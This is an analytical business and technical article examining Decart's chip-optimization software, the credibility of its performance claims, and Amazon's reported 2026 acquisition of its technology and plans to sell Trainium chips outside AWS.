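For Lucy 2, released in January 2026, Decart went further and used what it calls mega-kernels. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), published a few months earlier by Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, describes an extreme case: fusing a small language model's entire calculation into a single kernel. A GPU normally waits for one kernel to finish before it starts the next, which keeps the data safe but leaves some processing units idle. Without those pauses, the group's programmers had to write their own signals to show when each piece of data was ready and stop simultaneous operations from competing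 for on-chip memory.

A mega-kernel depends on the details of both the model and the chip. For instance, the size of the chip's fast memory and the way the chip divides it determine how much data the kernel can keep close to the arithmetic units. Fusing more of a model may make it run faster, but less of Decart's resulting code will be usable on another maker's chip.

Decart also fits the model to the chip. According to Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2*, its engineers run many tiny tests on an accelerator to learn how many clock cycles each operation takes, then choose the model's architecture accordingly. Trainium suited Decart particularly well. Orian Leitersdorf said at re:Invent that on other chips the model had lost too much time sending intermediate results to main memory and back. On Trainium, Decart could keep these results in SBUF, each core's own memory, for the entire model. Trainium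 also has separate hardware for exchanging data between chips, which let Decart run those exchanges at the same time as the arithmetic.

Decart's *Lucy 2.5*, from July 2026, adds quantization and sparse attention. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, which Decart says made operations limited by arithmetic up to four times as fast. Sparse attention skips the parts of the attention calculation that would hardly affect the result. One of the number formats used for quantization, NVFP4, is Nvidia's own 4-bit format, so Decart must have done at least some of this work for Nvidia's GPUs.

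### What it has not disclosed

These techniques are all well known, and other companies use them too. DOS might be special in how quickly it applies them to a new model or chip, but Decart has published very little about that. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether Decart's "proprietary compilers" replace the chipmakers' own. On Trainium, Decart wrote kernels in Amazon's language, NKI, and relied on Amazon's profiler, so at least part of its work there was built on Amazon's tools.

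Decart also hasn't disclosed how much of the tuning is automatic. If DOS is mostly a compiler that finds good fusions by itself, Amazon could build it into Neuron, and every Trainium customer would benefit. If it is mostly a set of measuring tools and kernels used by very good engineers, Amazon is getting a team that can help only a few customers at a time, since Decart has just over a hundred employees. The emphasis on designing models around the chip suggests that DOS depends mostly on engineers, but the licenses sold to other companies suggest that at least part of it works without Decart's engineers doing everything themselves.

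### Portable code or faster retuning

According to Decart's product page, DOS tunes each model for every chip it runs on. The customer still ends up with different kernels for each chip, but gets them sooner. This differs from the slogan on Decart's home page, "Your workload shouldn't care what it runs on," which, read literally, means code that runs anywhere.

SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026) reports that optimizing a model for a new chip can take months, and that Decart says DOS reduces this to a few weeks. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) distinguishes compatibility, which determines whether familiar code can run on Trainium, from optimization, which determines how well it runs. TorchNeuron handles compatibility and DOS handles optimization. Some press accounts credit DOS with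 making code portable, but Amazon's own TorchNeuron already does that.

Faster tuning can still reduce lock-in, because time is part of what makes switching hard. The invented port to chip B saved 15% of the computing bill. If tuning takes one month instead of four, a buyer with a $1 billion annual bill starts saving three months earlier and gains about $38 million. A buyer with a $10 million bill gains about $380,000. According to Contrary Research, Decart's licenses have been worth millions of dollars each, so the smaller buyer could hardly have afforded one. Amazon could change this by giving the software to all its Trainium customers.

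Decart's claim of "weeks instead of months" is also less impressive than it would have been a year or two earlier. Anthropic said that Claude did most of a port to AMD's MI355X in about three days, although the port covered only prompt processing for one model. Decart's claim is no more detailed than Anthropic's. Neither company has published how close its method came to the chip's best speed, which a customer would need to know to compare them.

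### The performance claims

Decart's numbers are spread over its own pages and a statement on a customer page from AWS. They measure several different things.

| Claim | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens a second for AI agents | Decart, May 2026 | An "industry average" of around 200 |
| 1,500 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b | Decart, product page | None given |
| 8 times as many tokens a second on TPUs | Decart, product page | Unnamed "baseline" |
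| 30 times as many frames a second on Trainium | Decart, product page | Unnamed "baseline" |
| Up to 4 times as many frames on Trainium, with latency down from 40 to 10 milliseconds | Dean Leitersdorf, quoted by AWS | Unnamed "top GPUs" |
| More than 100 times the cost efficiency | Decart, May 2026 | None given |
| Over 80% MFU for Lucy 2 on Trainium3 | Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs, quoted by Decart | The chip's peak rate, in an unstated number format |

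The speed on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the easiest to compare with other companies' results. In *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking e análise de provedores de API*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the median speed of 16 online services is about 220 tokens a second, so 200 is a reasonable figure for an average service. But Cerebras reaches 1,765 on its wafer-sized chips. The firm's *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers the same model at a lower reasoning setting, lists 615 for Fireworks, which uses GPUs. Decart's 1,500 would be about seven times the median but only two and a half times Fireworks' speed. According to the product page, responses are up to three times as fast as those of "leading systems", which fits the comparison with Fireworks much better than the one with the median.

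Neither list includes Decart, and no other independent tester appears to have measured DOS. Independent tests can give much lower speeds than a company announces. Cerebras announced about 3,000 tokens a second for the same model in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025), but Artificial Analysis measured a speed about 40% lower. The tests use prompts of 10,000 tokens, and a company's own demonstration may use much shorter ones.

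Decart's speed is at least physically possible. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion of its parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second can read them about 1,600 times a second. A provider can go faster by splitting the model among several chips, or by having a small model predict several tokens ahead so the large one can check them in one pass.

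But speed for one user is a poor measure of cost. In tests of this model by SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's B200 processed 22,825 tokens a second in total when each user received 155 a second, and 6,328 when each user received 330. The cost per million tokens rose from 2 cents to 8. Any provider can make answers faster by serving fewer people on each chip. Software is better only if it gives each user more speed at the same total, or a higher total at the same speed. Decart's product page charts both quantities for an Nvidia GPU, but it compares DOS with a "market average" and doesn't identify the GPU or the systems in the average.

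Amazon's Bedrock, through which AWS customers rent access to models, is one of the slow services on Artificial Analysis' list. It ran gpt-oss-120b at 67 tokens a second, and only two other services were slower. Amazon may have chosen to serve more users per chip at a lower speed. Still, Decart's engineers seem to have plenty to improve at Amazon before any new customers move to Trainium.

### Where a hundredfold gain could come from

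Better use of a chip can't explain gains of 30 or 100 times. MFU can't exceed 100%, so a model that runs at 40% can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chip unless the model or its number format changes. In the AccelOpt tests, the starting kernels, mostly from Amazon's compiler, already ran at almost half of Trainium's maximum speed. Joe Rowell of Poolside, which trains its own language models, said at re:Invent that ordinary PyTorch code might get 80% of the way on Trainium and that his team wrote NKI kernels for the rest.

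If the 30-fold gain on Trainium refers to a model that reached 80% MFU, and the baseline was the same model on the same chip, the baseline's MFU would have been 2.7%. A first attempt could be that slow if, for example, some operations ran on the server's CPU. More likely, Decart also changed the model, by using fewer passes per frame, fewer parameters, shorter number formats or sparse attention. Such changes do save money, but a customer has to be willing to alter its model, perhaps retrain it, and check that the results are still good enough.

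The cost figures are hard to reconcile. Contrary Research reports that Decart's engineers claim to have cut the cost of generating video from hundreds or even thousands of dollars an hour to less than $0.25. The product page gives $0.01 a second, which is $36 an hour. The AI platform fal charges $0.04 a second, or $144 an hour, for Decart's current generation of live editing, according to its listing for *Lucy 2.5*. Prices include profit and delivery costs, and the lowest figure may refer to a much smaller model. Even so, $0.25 and $144 differ by a factor of more than 500, which makes "100 times cheaper" almost meaningless without a named model and resolution.

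The drop in latency from 40 to 10 milliseconds may not be evidence for DOS. Dean Leitersdorf mentioned it while comparing Trainium with GPUs, and Decart presumably used its own software on both. The figures in his brother's talk support this reading. Trainium2 ran Lucy 2 twice as fast as the best GPUs, and Trainium3 doubled that speed, which gives the same factor of four. If so, the result shows that Trainium's hardware suits this model. GeekRadar adds that Decart gave no resolution, batch size or measure of picture quality, and that the 10 milliseconds covers only processing, not the whole delay between a movement and the picture a viewer sees.

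### Lucy 2 and the 80% figure

An MFU above 80% would be remarkable for a complete model. Google reported 46% for PaLM and Meta reported at most 43% for the largest Llama 3, while Anthropic's 90% on Trainium3 was for individual kernels. But the PaLM and Llama 3 figures come from training on thousands of chips, which have to wait for one another much more often than the few chips that serve a live video.

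It is unclear whether the 80% figure applies to training or inference. In the transcript of his talk, Orian Leitersdorf gives it while discussing porting models "to train on Trainium3", but Bshara's statement five months later mentions neither training nor inference. The distinction matters because training can process many videos at once, which makes it easier to keep a chip busy than serving one live stream. Neither of them gave the number format. Trainium3's peak is 2,517 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic but only 671 trillion in 16-bit. If Lucy 2 ran in 16-bit, 80% MFU would be 537 trillion operations a second, or 21% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

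The bigger problem for other customers is that Lucy is the kind of model that makes high MFU possible. It processes a whole frame in each pass, divided into many small patches. If there are 2,000 patches, the chip can read a parameter once and use it 2,000 times. A language model answering one user produces one token at a time, so the chip uses each parameter only once per read.

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the limit depends on the ratio between the chip's two speeds, which engineers call the ridge point, as *3.7 Kernel Fusion and Flash Attention* explains:

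**ridge point = peak operations per second / bytes per second from memory**

AWS gives Trainium3's memory bandwidth as 4.9 terabytes a second and its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 2.52 petaflops. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chip's ridge point, about 514 operations per byte. A calculation that does fewer operations for each byte it reads will leave the arithmetic units idle some of the time.

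With 8-bit weights, each parameter takes one byte, and the chip does two operations with it per token, a multiplication and an addition. One user's text stream therefore needs 2 operations per byte, and its MFU can't exceed 2/514, or about 0.4%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, reading the parameters takes 14.3 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds. Even perfect kernels couldn't produce more than 70 tokens a second for that user. The 2,000 patches of a video frame would need 4,000 operations per byte, almost eight times the ridge point, so arithmetic would limit the speed and good kernels could bring MFU close to 100%.

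A language model's MFU rises when the chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each of them. The chip reaches its arithmetic limit at about 257 simultaneous users. But it also has to store and read intermediate results computed from each user's earlier text. After loading the 70-billion-parameter model, Trainium3 has 74 gigabytes of memory left, or 0.29 gigabytes for each of 257 users. For a model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with these results stored in 8-bit form, that is enough for only about 1,800 tokens per user. Reading all 74 gigabytes of results would take longer than reading the parameters, so MFU would stay below 50%. Coding agents often work with tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves room for far fewer users.

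For this reason, a text service could run at 5% MFU with excellent software, and Bshara's figure doesn't predict how much it would save. DOS might still help such a service a lot through fusion, smaller number formats or better use of memory, but this would increase tokens per dollar and not necessarily MFU.

MFU also depends on decisions the model's designers make. Attention vectors of 64 numbers fill only half of Trainium's grid. Doubling their length to 128 lets the chip do twice as much arithmetic in the same time, which doubles MFU for that step but gives the viewer no extra frames. Bshara's colleagues at Annapurna and Decart's engineers worked on the chip and the model together, so they could make many choices of this kind. A company that brings a finished model to Trainium can't change its dimensions without retraining it. GeekRadar suggests that a better test for live video would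 fix the resolution and quality, count the late frames, and calculate the cost of those that arrive on time.

Other companies can run this kind of model well on Trainium too. Yotta Labs' *Difflet* (2026) reports running six image and video diffusion models there, with up to 4.1 times as much output per dollar as on Nvidia's H100. Yotta Labs sells such services, and the H100 was about four years old by then. But *Difflet* points out that diffusion models consist mostly of matrix multiplication and attention, and need little that only CUDA provides. Video generation may be one of the easiest kinds of AI work to move away from Nvidia, even without Decart.

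### Faster Nvidia chips

DOS began as a way to get more out of GPUs, and the only detailed chart on its product page is for an Nvidia GPU. There is a market for this even though Nvidia tunes its own libraries for every new generation. Modular explains in its handbook that those libraries cover common patterns and often lag behind when models change. A laboratory with a new kind of attention can therefore gain from DOS without considering another chip.

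Nvidia had good reason to invest in Decart in May 2026, although the software also works on rivals' chips. ActuIA's *Why Nvidia is Betting on Decart* interprets the investment as a way to gain a position in that layer of software. Nvidia also benefits in a simpler way, because customers have less reason to leave its GPUs when software gets more work out of them for the same rent.

The invented chips A and B show how this could happen. At 40% MFU, chip A cost $2.08 per useful exaflop, and chip B became the better buy at $1.76 when better software raised its MFU from 25% to 45%. But if the same software also raises chip A's MFU to 60%, chip A's cost falls to $1.39, and chip B would have to reach 57% to match it. Customers on both chips save money, but those on chip A have no reason to switch.

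Amazon can decide which chips Decart's engineers work on, but it can't neglect Nvidia's, because AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in two years and making each even slightly more productive would be worth a great deal. For the purchase to weaken Nvidia's hold on customers, DOS has to improve Trainium more than it improves Nvidia's GPUs. It probably can, because Nvidia's software has had many more years of tuning and has less room for improvement.

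## The sale of Decart, May to November 2026

In May 2026 Decart raised $300 million at a valuation of nearly $4 billion, up from $3.1 billion in August 2025. Nvidia was a new investor, and Amazon was a strategic customer. *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026), in the Israeli business daily Globes, names Radical Ventures, Atreides Management and the venture arms of Toyota, Adobe and eBay among the other investors. Decart had by then raised $450 million in total.

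Amazon had been working with Decart since 2025, and Dean Leitersdorf demonstrated live video at Amazon's conference that December. CTech, an Israeli technology site, described Decart as one of the first companies to show gains from running its model on Amazon's chips instead of Nvidia's. Amazon (2025) advertised the fourfold speedup and claimed that Trainium cost Decart half as much as GPUs. A later partnership let AWS customers use Decart's technology in media, trading, advertising and robotics.

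### From a funding round to an auction

On 10 August Globes reported that Decart was negotiating a sale after offers of about $5 billion, one of them probably from Nvidia. Neither company commented. Three days later the reported buyer was Anthropic. Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was about to make its first purchase in Israel. The reported price was about $6 billion, which would have made it Anthropic's largest acquisition. International Business Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Eyes $6 Billion Deal For Nvidia-Backed Decart AI* (2026) gives lower computing costs as the motive.

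On 14 August, Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) listed Amazon, SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius as interested in Decart, and reported that Nvidia had left the talks. Accounts differ on whether Nvidia or Decart ended them.

For a few weeks Anthropic looked like the most likely buyer. On 16 August, Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026) treated the purchase as expected. Anthropic would have paid in its own shares. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli AI startup Decart nears multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, Decart's shareholders thought the shares would bring them a higher return because Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion. By September, Anthropic had decided against the deal.

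Anthropic's reasons for not buying Decart are unclear. In July it had described how Claude did most of the work of moving to AMD's MI355X, so it may have concluded that it could manage without Decart. But a month later it was still considering buying the company for $6 billion. Few companies know better what AI models can do with kernels, so Anthropic's interest is fairly good evidence that human optimization experts were still worth a lot in the summer of 2026.

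Amazon seems to have started serious negotiations soon after Anthropic withdrew. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) says the negotiations lasted two months, which means they began in late September. The Wall Street Journal reported the talks in October. *Amazon in talks with AI startup Decart over possible $7B acquisition* (Wheatley, 2026) and *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup* (Bishop, 2026) also covered them, and the latter notes that Decart hadn't disclosed its revenue. Amazon announced the agreement on 23 November, by which time the reported price had risen to about $7.5 billion.

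### The terms

Amazon has confirmed only part of what the press has reported. *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, summarizes Amazon's announcement in some detail. Most of the financial terms come from Globes, including its Hebrew edition, where *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים* (גלעד, 2026) describes what Decart's employees will receive.

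| Term | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The technology behind DOS | Official |
| People | Three founders, with their researchers and engineers | Official |
| Conditions | Regulatory approval and other usual closing conditions | Official |
| Price | About $7.5 billion | Reported by Bloomberg, from one person familiar with the matter |
| Decart's AI models | Not included | Reported by Bloomberg, from the same person |
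| Payment | In shares, if Decart's team meets certain targets over five years | Reported by Globes |
| Founders' share | $4.8 billion, most of it in the later years, and in full only if they stay for five | Reported by Globes |
| Employees' share | About $450 million among roughly 100 people | Reported by גלעד |

The reported sums are consistent with one another. The founders own about 64% of Decart, and 64% of $7.5 billion is $4.8 billion. Globes puts the founders and employees together at about 70%, so the employees' 6% comes to $450 million. If Decart passes on all the money and every share earns the same, outside investors would get about $2.25 billion, five times what they put in. The split therefore follows ownership and doesn't show how Amazon values the founders compared with the software.

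The form of payment is less certain. Globes writes that Amazon will pay in shares, but in the same article estimates the founders' taxes assuming an all-cash payment.

The five-year condition matters more, because it means that $7.5 billion is what Amazon pays if things go well. If the founders left early, Amazon would keep a large part of their $4.8 billion. Money that arrives late is also worth less to the sellers. Suppose Amazon owed exactly $7.5 billion in five equal payments, one at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments would be worth about $5.7 billion today, slightly less than the price Anthropic was considering. (If Amazon has instead promised a fixed number of shares, they could gain value in the meantime.)

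גלעד (2026), in *אמזון או אנתרופיק*, finds that the two offers differed in payment timing and conditions for employees. Anthropic's shares might have become easy to sell once it went public. The rise from $6 billion to $7.5 billion may therefore compensate for a longer wait rather than show that Decart was worth more to Amazon.

### What is left of Decart

Deutscher describes the deal as a purchase of Decart's "key assets", which is more accurate than the many headlines that said Amazon was buying Decart. Amazon made similar deals in 2024 with Adept, which built AI agents, and Covariant, which made software for robots. Each time, it hired the founders and licensed the technology, and a smaller company carried on without them. Critics have called such deals a way around merger review. Amazon isn't avoiding review this time, since it announced that the purchase depends on regulators' approval.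 Peddie wrote on 30 November that approval was still pending.

If Bloomberg's source is right, Decart will keep Lucy and its other models. Its website advertises a new version, Lucy 2.6. But the engineers who tune those models for each chip are leaving. To keep up with each new generation of hardware, Decart would need to replace them, or get a license to use DOS and help from Amazon. It is unclear who will run the company and whether Amazon has promised it a license or help.

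It is also unclear whether Amazon will keep supporting DOS customers. Nvidia closed the services of OctoAI and CentML within weeks of buying them. Amazon has more reason to keep DOS going for customers on Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, since it rents out both. It has little reason to improve Google's TPUs, which it doesn't offer, so customers who use DOS on TPUs are the most likely to lose support.

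### Amazon's words and the press's

In the announcement, which Dina quotes, Peter DeSantis said, "Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip." This remark is about efficiency and applies to Nvidia's chips as well as Amazon's. DeSantis is responsible for both Amazon's AI models and its chips, so he has an interest in cheaper computing even if Trainium gains no customers. Amazon's other stated aims, better custom chips and better inference, are also about efficiency. Dean Leitersdorf said Amazon would give his team scale, customers and infrastructure.

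Decart had been selling DOS with much the same argument. On its product page, Decart tells customers that chipmakers can't keep up with demand for AI computing, and that DOS gets more out of the chips customers already have.

Several news organizations kept to this account. Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026) describes a deal to make AI faster and cheaper for AWS customers and doesn't mention Nvidia. *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026), from the Seattle television station KIRO 7, also emphasizes chip performance and lower training costs. Dina mentions Nvidia only to explain that Amazon presents Trainium as a rival to Nvidia's GPUs.

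Others gave the deal a second purpose, which was to help Amazon rely less on Nvidia or compete with it. This idea was circulating before Amazon had confirmed anything. Gerke's *Bindung von NVIDIA lösen*, a German report on the October talks, had "loosening the tie to Nvidia" in its headline. Slashdot's *Amazon In Talks To Buy AI Startup Decart For Around $7 Billion* (2026) suggested that DOS could be particularly useful to AWS because it speeds up the tuning of models for different processors. After the announcement, 24matins' *Avec le rachat de Decart, Amazon veut donner un sérieux coup d'accélérateur* (2026) said that Amazon meant to strengthen its position against Nvidia, because Decart's software would make Amazon's chips faster and easier to adopt. Peddie links the deal to Amazon's plan to sell Trainium beyond its own data centers.

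These are inferences from Amazon's position in the chip market, but they may well be right. Amazon's silence about Nvidia is only weak evidence against them, because Amazon buys huge numbers of Nvidia's GPUs and would gain nothing by announcing an attack on its supplier. When the two companies expanded their partnership, Amazon quoted Matt Garman as saying that it had "invested deeply" to make AWS the best place to run Nvidia's technology. Amazon could mean that and still want its customers to have an alternative to Nvidia.

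### Cheaper inference

The simplest explanation for the purchase is that Amazon wants to spend less on computing. Spread over five years, $7.5 billion is $1.5 billion a year. Amazon would save that much if Decart's team cut the cost of $10 billion of computing a year by 15%, the saving in the hypothetical port to chip B. Amazon said in February that it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, mostly in its cloud business, so $10 billion a year isn't unrealistic.

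Amazon doesn't get all the savings its software makes possible. When it sells answers by the token, as it does through Bedrock, faster software lowers Amazon's cost per answer. When it rents out chips by the hour, a customer whose model runs faster rents fewer hours, and Amazon earns less unless it raises the price or rents the idle chips to someone else, which it probably can while accelerators are scarce. Anthropic, which writes its own Trainium kernels, may not need DOS.

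The list of bidders supports this explanation. Anthropic buys computing from several suppliers and has no chip of its own to sell, yet it considered paying 80% of what Amazon is reportedly paying. SpaceX runs some of the world's largest clusters of Nvidia GPUs, and Nebius rents such GPUs to others. None of the three would profit much from making Trainium easier to adopt, so most of Decart's value to a buyer must have come from something else, most likely cheaper computing.

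### Scarce engineers

Before the sale, people in the industry told Globes that Decart's engineers were more likely to attract a buyer than its products, citing low sales and a change in what the company made. They wrongly doubted that anyone intended to buy Decart, but the terms of the deal suggest they were right about the engineers. Amazon is holding back most of the founders' money until the later years of a five-year commitment, which it would have no reason to do if it wanted only finished code. Globes calls five years exceptionally long for such a commitment.

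Amazon has done very well from a similar purchase before. It paid about $375 million for Annapurna Labs, whose engineers went on to design Trainium. Annapurna's Nafea Bshara led the purchase of Decart, according to Globes, and he had seen Decart's engineers work on his chips. GeekRadar similarly describes a chip designer buying software from one of its customers. Amazon could judge the team by its results on Trainium, which would have been harder for other bidders.

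Still, Amazon is paying about 20 times as much for Decart as it paid for Annapurna, or roughly $75 million per employee. Amazon could hire many kernel engineers for $75 million, but it would have to find them, and they would not have already worked together on Trainium. The price makes more sense if Amazon also values the software, or if it expects a hundred people to improve the output of more than a million chips.

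### Keeping Decart from competitors

Amazon may also have wanted to stop someone else from buying Decart. If Nvidia had bought it, Nvidia would probably have put the team to work on GPUs, as it did with the engineers from Deci. Amazon would have lost one of the best demonstrations of what Trainium can do, and Nvidia would have gained people who knew Trainium's strengths and weaknesses in detail.

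The timing makes this less likely to have been the main motive. The two most prominent rivals had reportedly left the talks by the time Amazon began its two months of negotiations, Nvidia by mid-August and Anthropic by September. Either could have come back, and SpaceX or Nebius may have stayed in. But Amazon had little to fear from a sale to Anthropic, since it owns a large stake in the company and would have gained from better Claude kernels on Trainium.

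### Weakening Nvidia's hold

According to Globes, Amazon is buying through Annapurna and will build Decart's technology into Trainium and Inferentia. The choice of Annapurna is the best evidence for the press's reading, because Amazon could have given the team to the people who run Bedrock if it had mainly wanted to lower Bedrock's cost. Amazon therefore seems to want better chips, which would make some customers more willing to leave Nvidia. But better chips would also save money for Amazon and its existing customers, so Annapurna's role doesn't show which of these Amazon cares about more.

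Nvidia's behavior is harder to interpret. The benefits of DOS for GPUs are enough to explain Nvidia's investment in May. If Nvidia had seen DOS as a serious danger to CUDA, it could easily have offered more than Amazon's $7.5 billion. Its stake didn't prevent the sale and will probably earn it a profit, since $7.5 billion is nearly twice the valuation at which it invested. Even if Nvidia had supplied the entire $300 million, its profit would be less than that, which is too little to have influenced it much.

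Nvidia may have held back because it expected trouble with regulators. In 2024 it waited eight months to complete its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides GPUs among many jobs, while competition authorities examined the deal. A bid for a company that also tuned rivals' chips could have taken longer. So Nvidia's failure to buy Decart suggests, but doesn't prove, that it wasn't very worried, particularly if Decart ended the talks.

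Peddie's argument depends on Amazon selling many Trainium chips to companies that install them in their own data centers, which hadn't yet happened when Amazon announced the deal. Inside AWS, Amazon's engineers can help a large customer tune its models and can fix a slow library on servers they control. A company that runs Trainium in its own data center will get less of that help and will compare the chip with Nvidia's by the software that comes with it. Many such sales would give Amazon a much stronger reason than it has had so far to use Decart's team to compete with CUDA.

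## Selling Trainium outside Amazon's cloud, and Nvidia's response

Amazon went from hinting that it might sell Trainium outside its cloud to setting a date for sales in less than seven months. In April 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders that Amazon might well sell racks of its chips to other companies one day. In June Peter DeSantis said at a technology conference in Paris that talks had begun. He didn't name the possible buyers, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), but he mentioned growing demand outside the United States for computing that customers control locally. Amazon said on its second-quarter earnings call that it was still evaluating the idea, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Then on 29 October Jassy told investors that sales would start in late 2027.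 Amazon didn't specify a buyer, price, volume or chip generation, according to Ehsan's *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (2026).

According to a Bloomberg feature published on 29 November, as summarized in TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), engineers led by Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS didn't build and with different types of networking equipment. Amazon has rehired Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to plan the sales. It will sell complete systems before single chips because most large buyers want equipment that works out of the box (Faisal, *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia*, 2026).

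AWS already offers to put Trainium in customers' buildings. Under its "AI Factory" service, announced in December 2025, the customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines. A company that buys Trainium outright will have to run it itself or pay someone other than AWS to run it.

Xie and colleagues write that the first chip on sale will be Trainium3, which will be about two years old by then. Its software should be mature, but Amazon plans to release the much faster Trainium4 at around the same time. Buyers of Trainium4 would get the better chip, but few people would have tested its kernels.

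DeSantis's remark about local control suggests that some buyers will be governments and companies outside the United States. AI laboratories that already use Trainium are also plausible customers. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on its own data centers. It would need far less help with the software than a first-time buyer.

### Selling or renting

Amazon doesn't have many spare chips to sell. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and Jassy said "everybody gets an allocation". DeSantis told Bloomberg that getting enough supply from TSMC would be the main challenge. Customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, *Amazon earnings preview*, 2026), and by April they had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

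DeSantis doesn't expect outside sales to take business from AWS, according to IT之家's *亚马逊AI主管：已就向外部出售实体Trainium芯片进行商谈* (2026). He may be right about customers who would never have used a cloud, but the chips sold to them would come out of the same allocation, so AWS would have fewer to rent to other customers.

Jassy has said that selling a chip brings in revenue at once, while renting it out can earn more over five or six years. Suppose a chip sells for $22,500, or rents for $1.50 an hour and is in use 80% of the time, with power and space costing 50 cents an hour. Renting would bring in about $30,700 after those costs over five years. Discounted at 10% a year, that is worth about $23,200 today, only slightly more than the sale price, so with numbers like these Amazon could reasonably do either. Immediate cash is attractive because Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the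 12 months to September, according to Amazon (2026).

Jassy has calculated that Amazon's chips would bring in about $50 billion a year if Amazon sold them as a chipmaker does, with AWS among the buyers. According to Le Fil IA's *Amazon prépare, selon Bloomberg, la vente de ses puces Trainium* (2026), management thinks this figure could double by the end of 2027 but doesn't offer that as a revenue forecast. Most of either sum would come from chips AWS uses itself. Ehsan reports that Nvidia's data-center business had revenue of $89 billion in one quarter.

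In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS's control and into a group under DeSantis, with its own profit-and-loss accounts, according to Xie and colleagues. Annapurna, which is buying Decart's technology, therefore has a financial reason to use DOS to win outside buyers, even if AWS would rather keep the engineers for its own services.

### What a cheaper chip is worth

TechSpot quotes SemiAnalysis's estimates of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip and about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. The GB200 is faster, so the gap per unit of computing is much smaller.

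| | Trainium3 | Nvidia GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated price | $20,000–25,000 | $53,000 |
| Peak in 8-bit (trillion operations a second) | 2,517 | 5,000 |
| Price per 8-bit petaflops | $7,900–9,900 | $10,600 |
| Peak in 4-bit (trillion operations a second) | 2,517 | 10,000 |
| Price per 4-bit petaflops | $7,900–9,900 | $5,300 |
| Memory speed | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price per TB/s | $4,100–5,100 | $6,600 |

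Trainium3 costs 6% to 25% less than the GB200 per unit of peak 8-bit compute. If a buyer's model reaches 40% MFU on the GB200, the buyer saves money on chips only if the model exceeds 30% to 37.5% on Trainium3. Trainium3's advantage is larger for work limited by memory speed, such as generating text for a few users, but it has no advantage for models that run well in 4-bit arithmetic.

### What Amazon can do inside its own cloud

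Many AWS customers never notice which chip they use. A developer sends text to Bedrock and gets text back, so Amazon can move the model from an Nvidia GPU to Trainium without any change to the developer's code. Jassy wrote in his April letter that Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium. Bedrock's token volume has since grown to almost 17 times what it was a year earlier, and Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

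CUDA doesn't lock in Bedrock's customers, because Amazon has done the porting for them. Bedrock has probably moved more small customers onto Trainium than any programming tool has. An outside buyer of Trainium wouldn't get this service unless Amazon supplied something similar with the hardware.

Amazon can provide engineers to its largest customers. TechSpot calls the two ways of programming Trainium "hard mode" and "easy mode", which correspond roughly to NKI and TorchNeuron. Diamant said Anthropic and OpenAI, which need the hard mode, would spend a lot of effort on the last 5% of performance. Most outside buyers will be too small to do that but will still want more speed than the easy mode gives, so DOS could be most useful to them.

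The cost of engineers per chip depends heavily on how many chips a buyer has. Anthropic needed dozens of engineers to run more than a million Trainium chips, according to Le Fil IA, a French site whose summaries are written by AI. If it employed 50 at $1 million a year each, they would cost $50 per chip a year. A buyer with 2,000 chips and five engineers at the same salary would pay $2,500 per chip a year, or $12,500 over five years, which is at least half the chip's estimated price.

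### What an outside buyer needs

First, the buyer has to install the system and connect it to the rest of its data center. AWS uses its own network cards and protocols, and Amazon's software for exchanging data between servers was developed alongside them. Other data centers use equipment from companies such as Cisco and Arista, which is probably why Amazon is testing different kinds. Decart's engineers know how to reduce communication delays by keeping the chips calculating while data moves between them, as they did for Lucy on Trainium, but that helps only once the network works. Installing the machines and making the network reliable is Annapurna's job.

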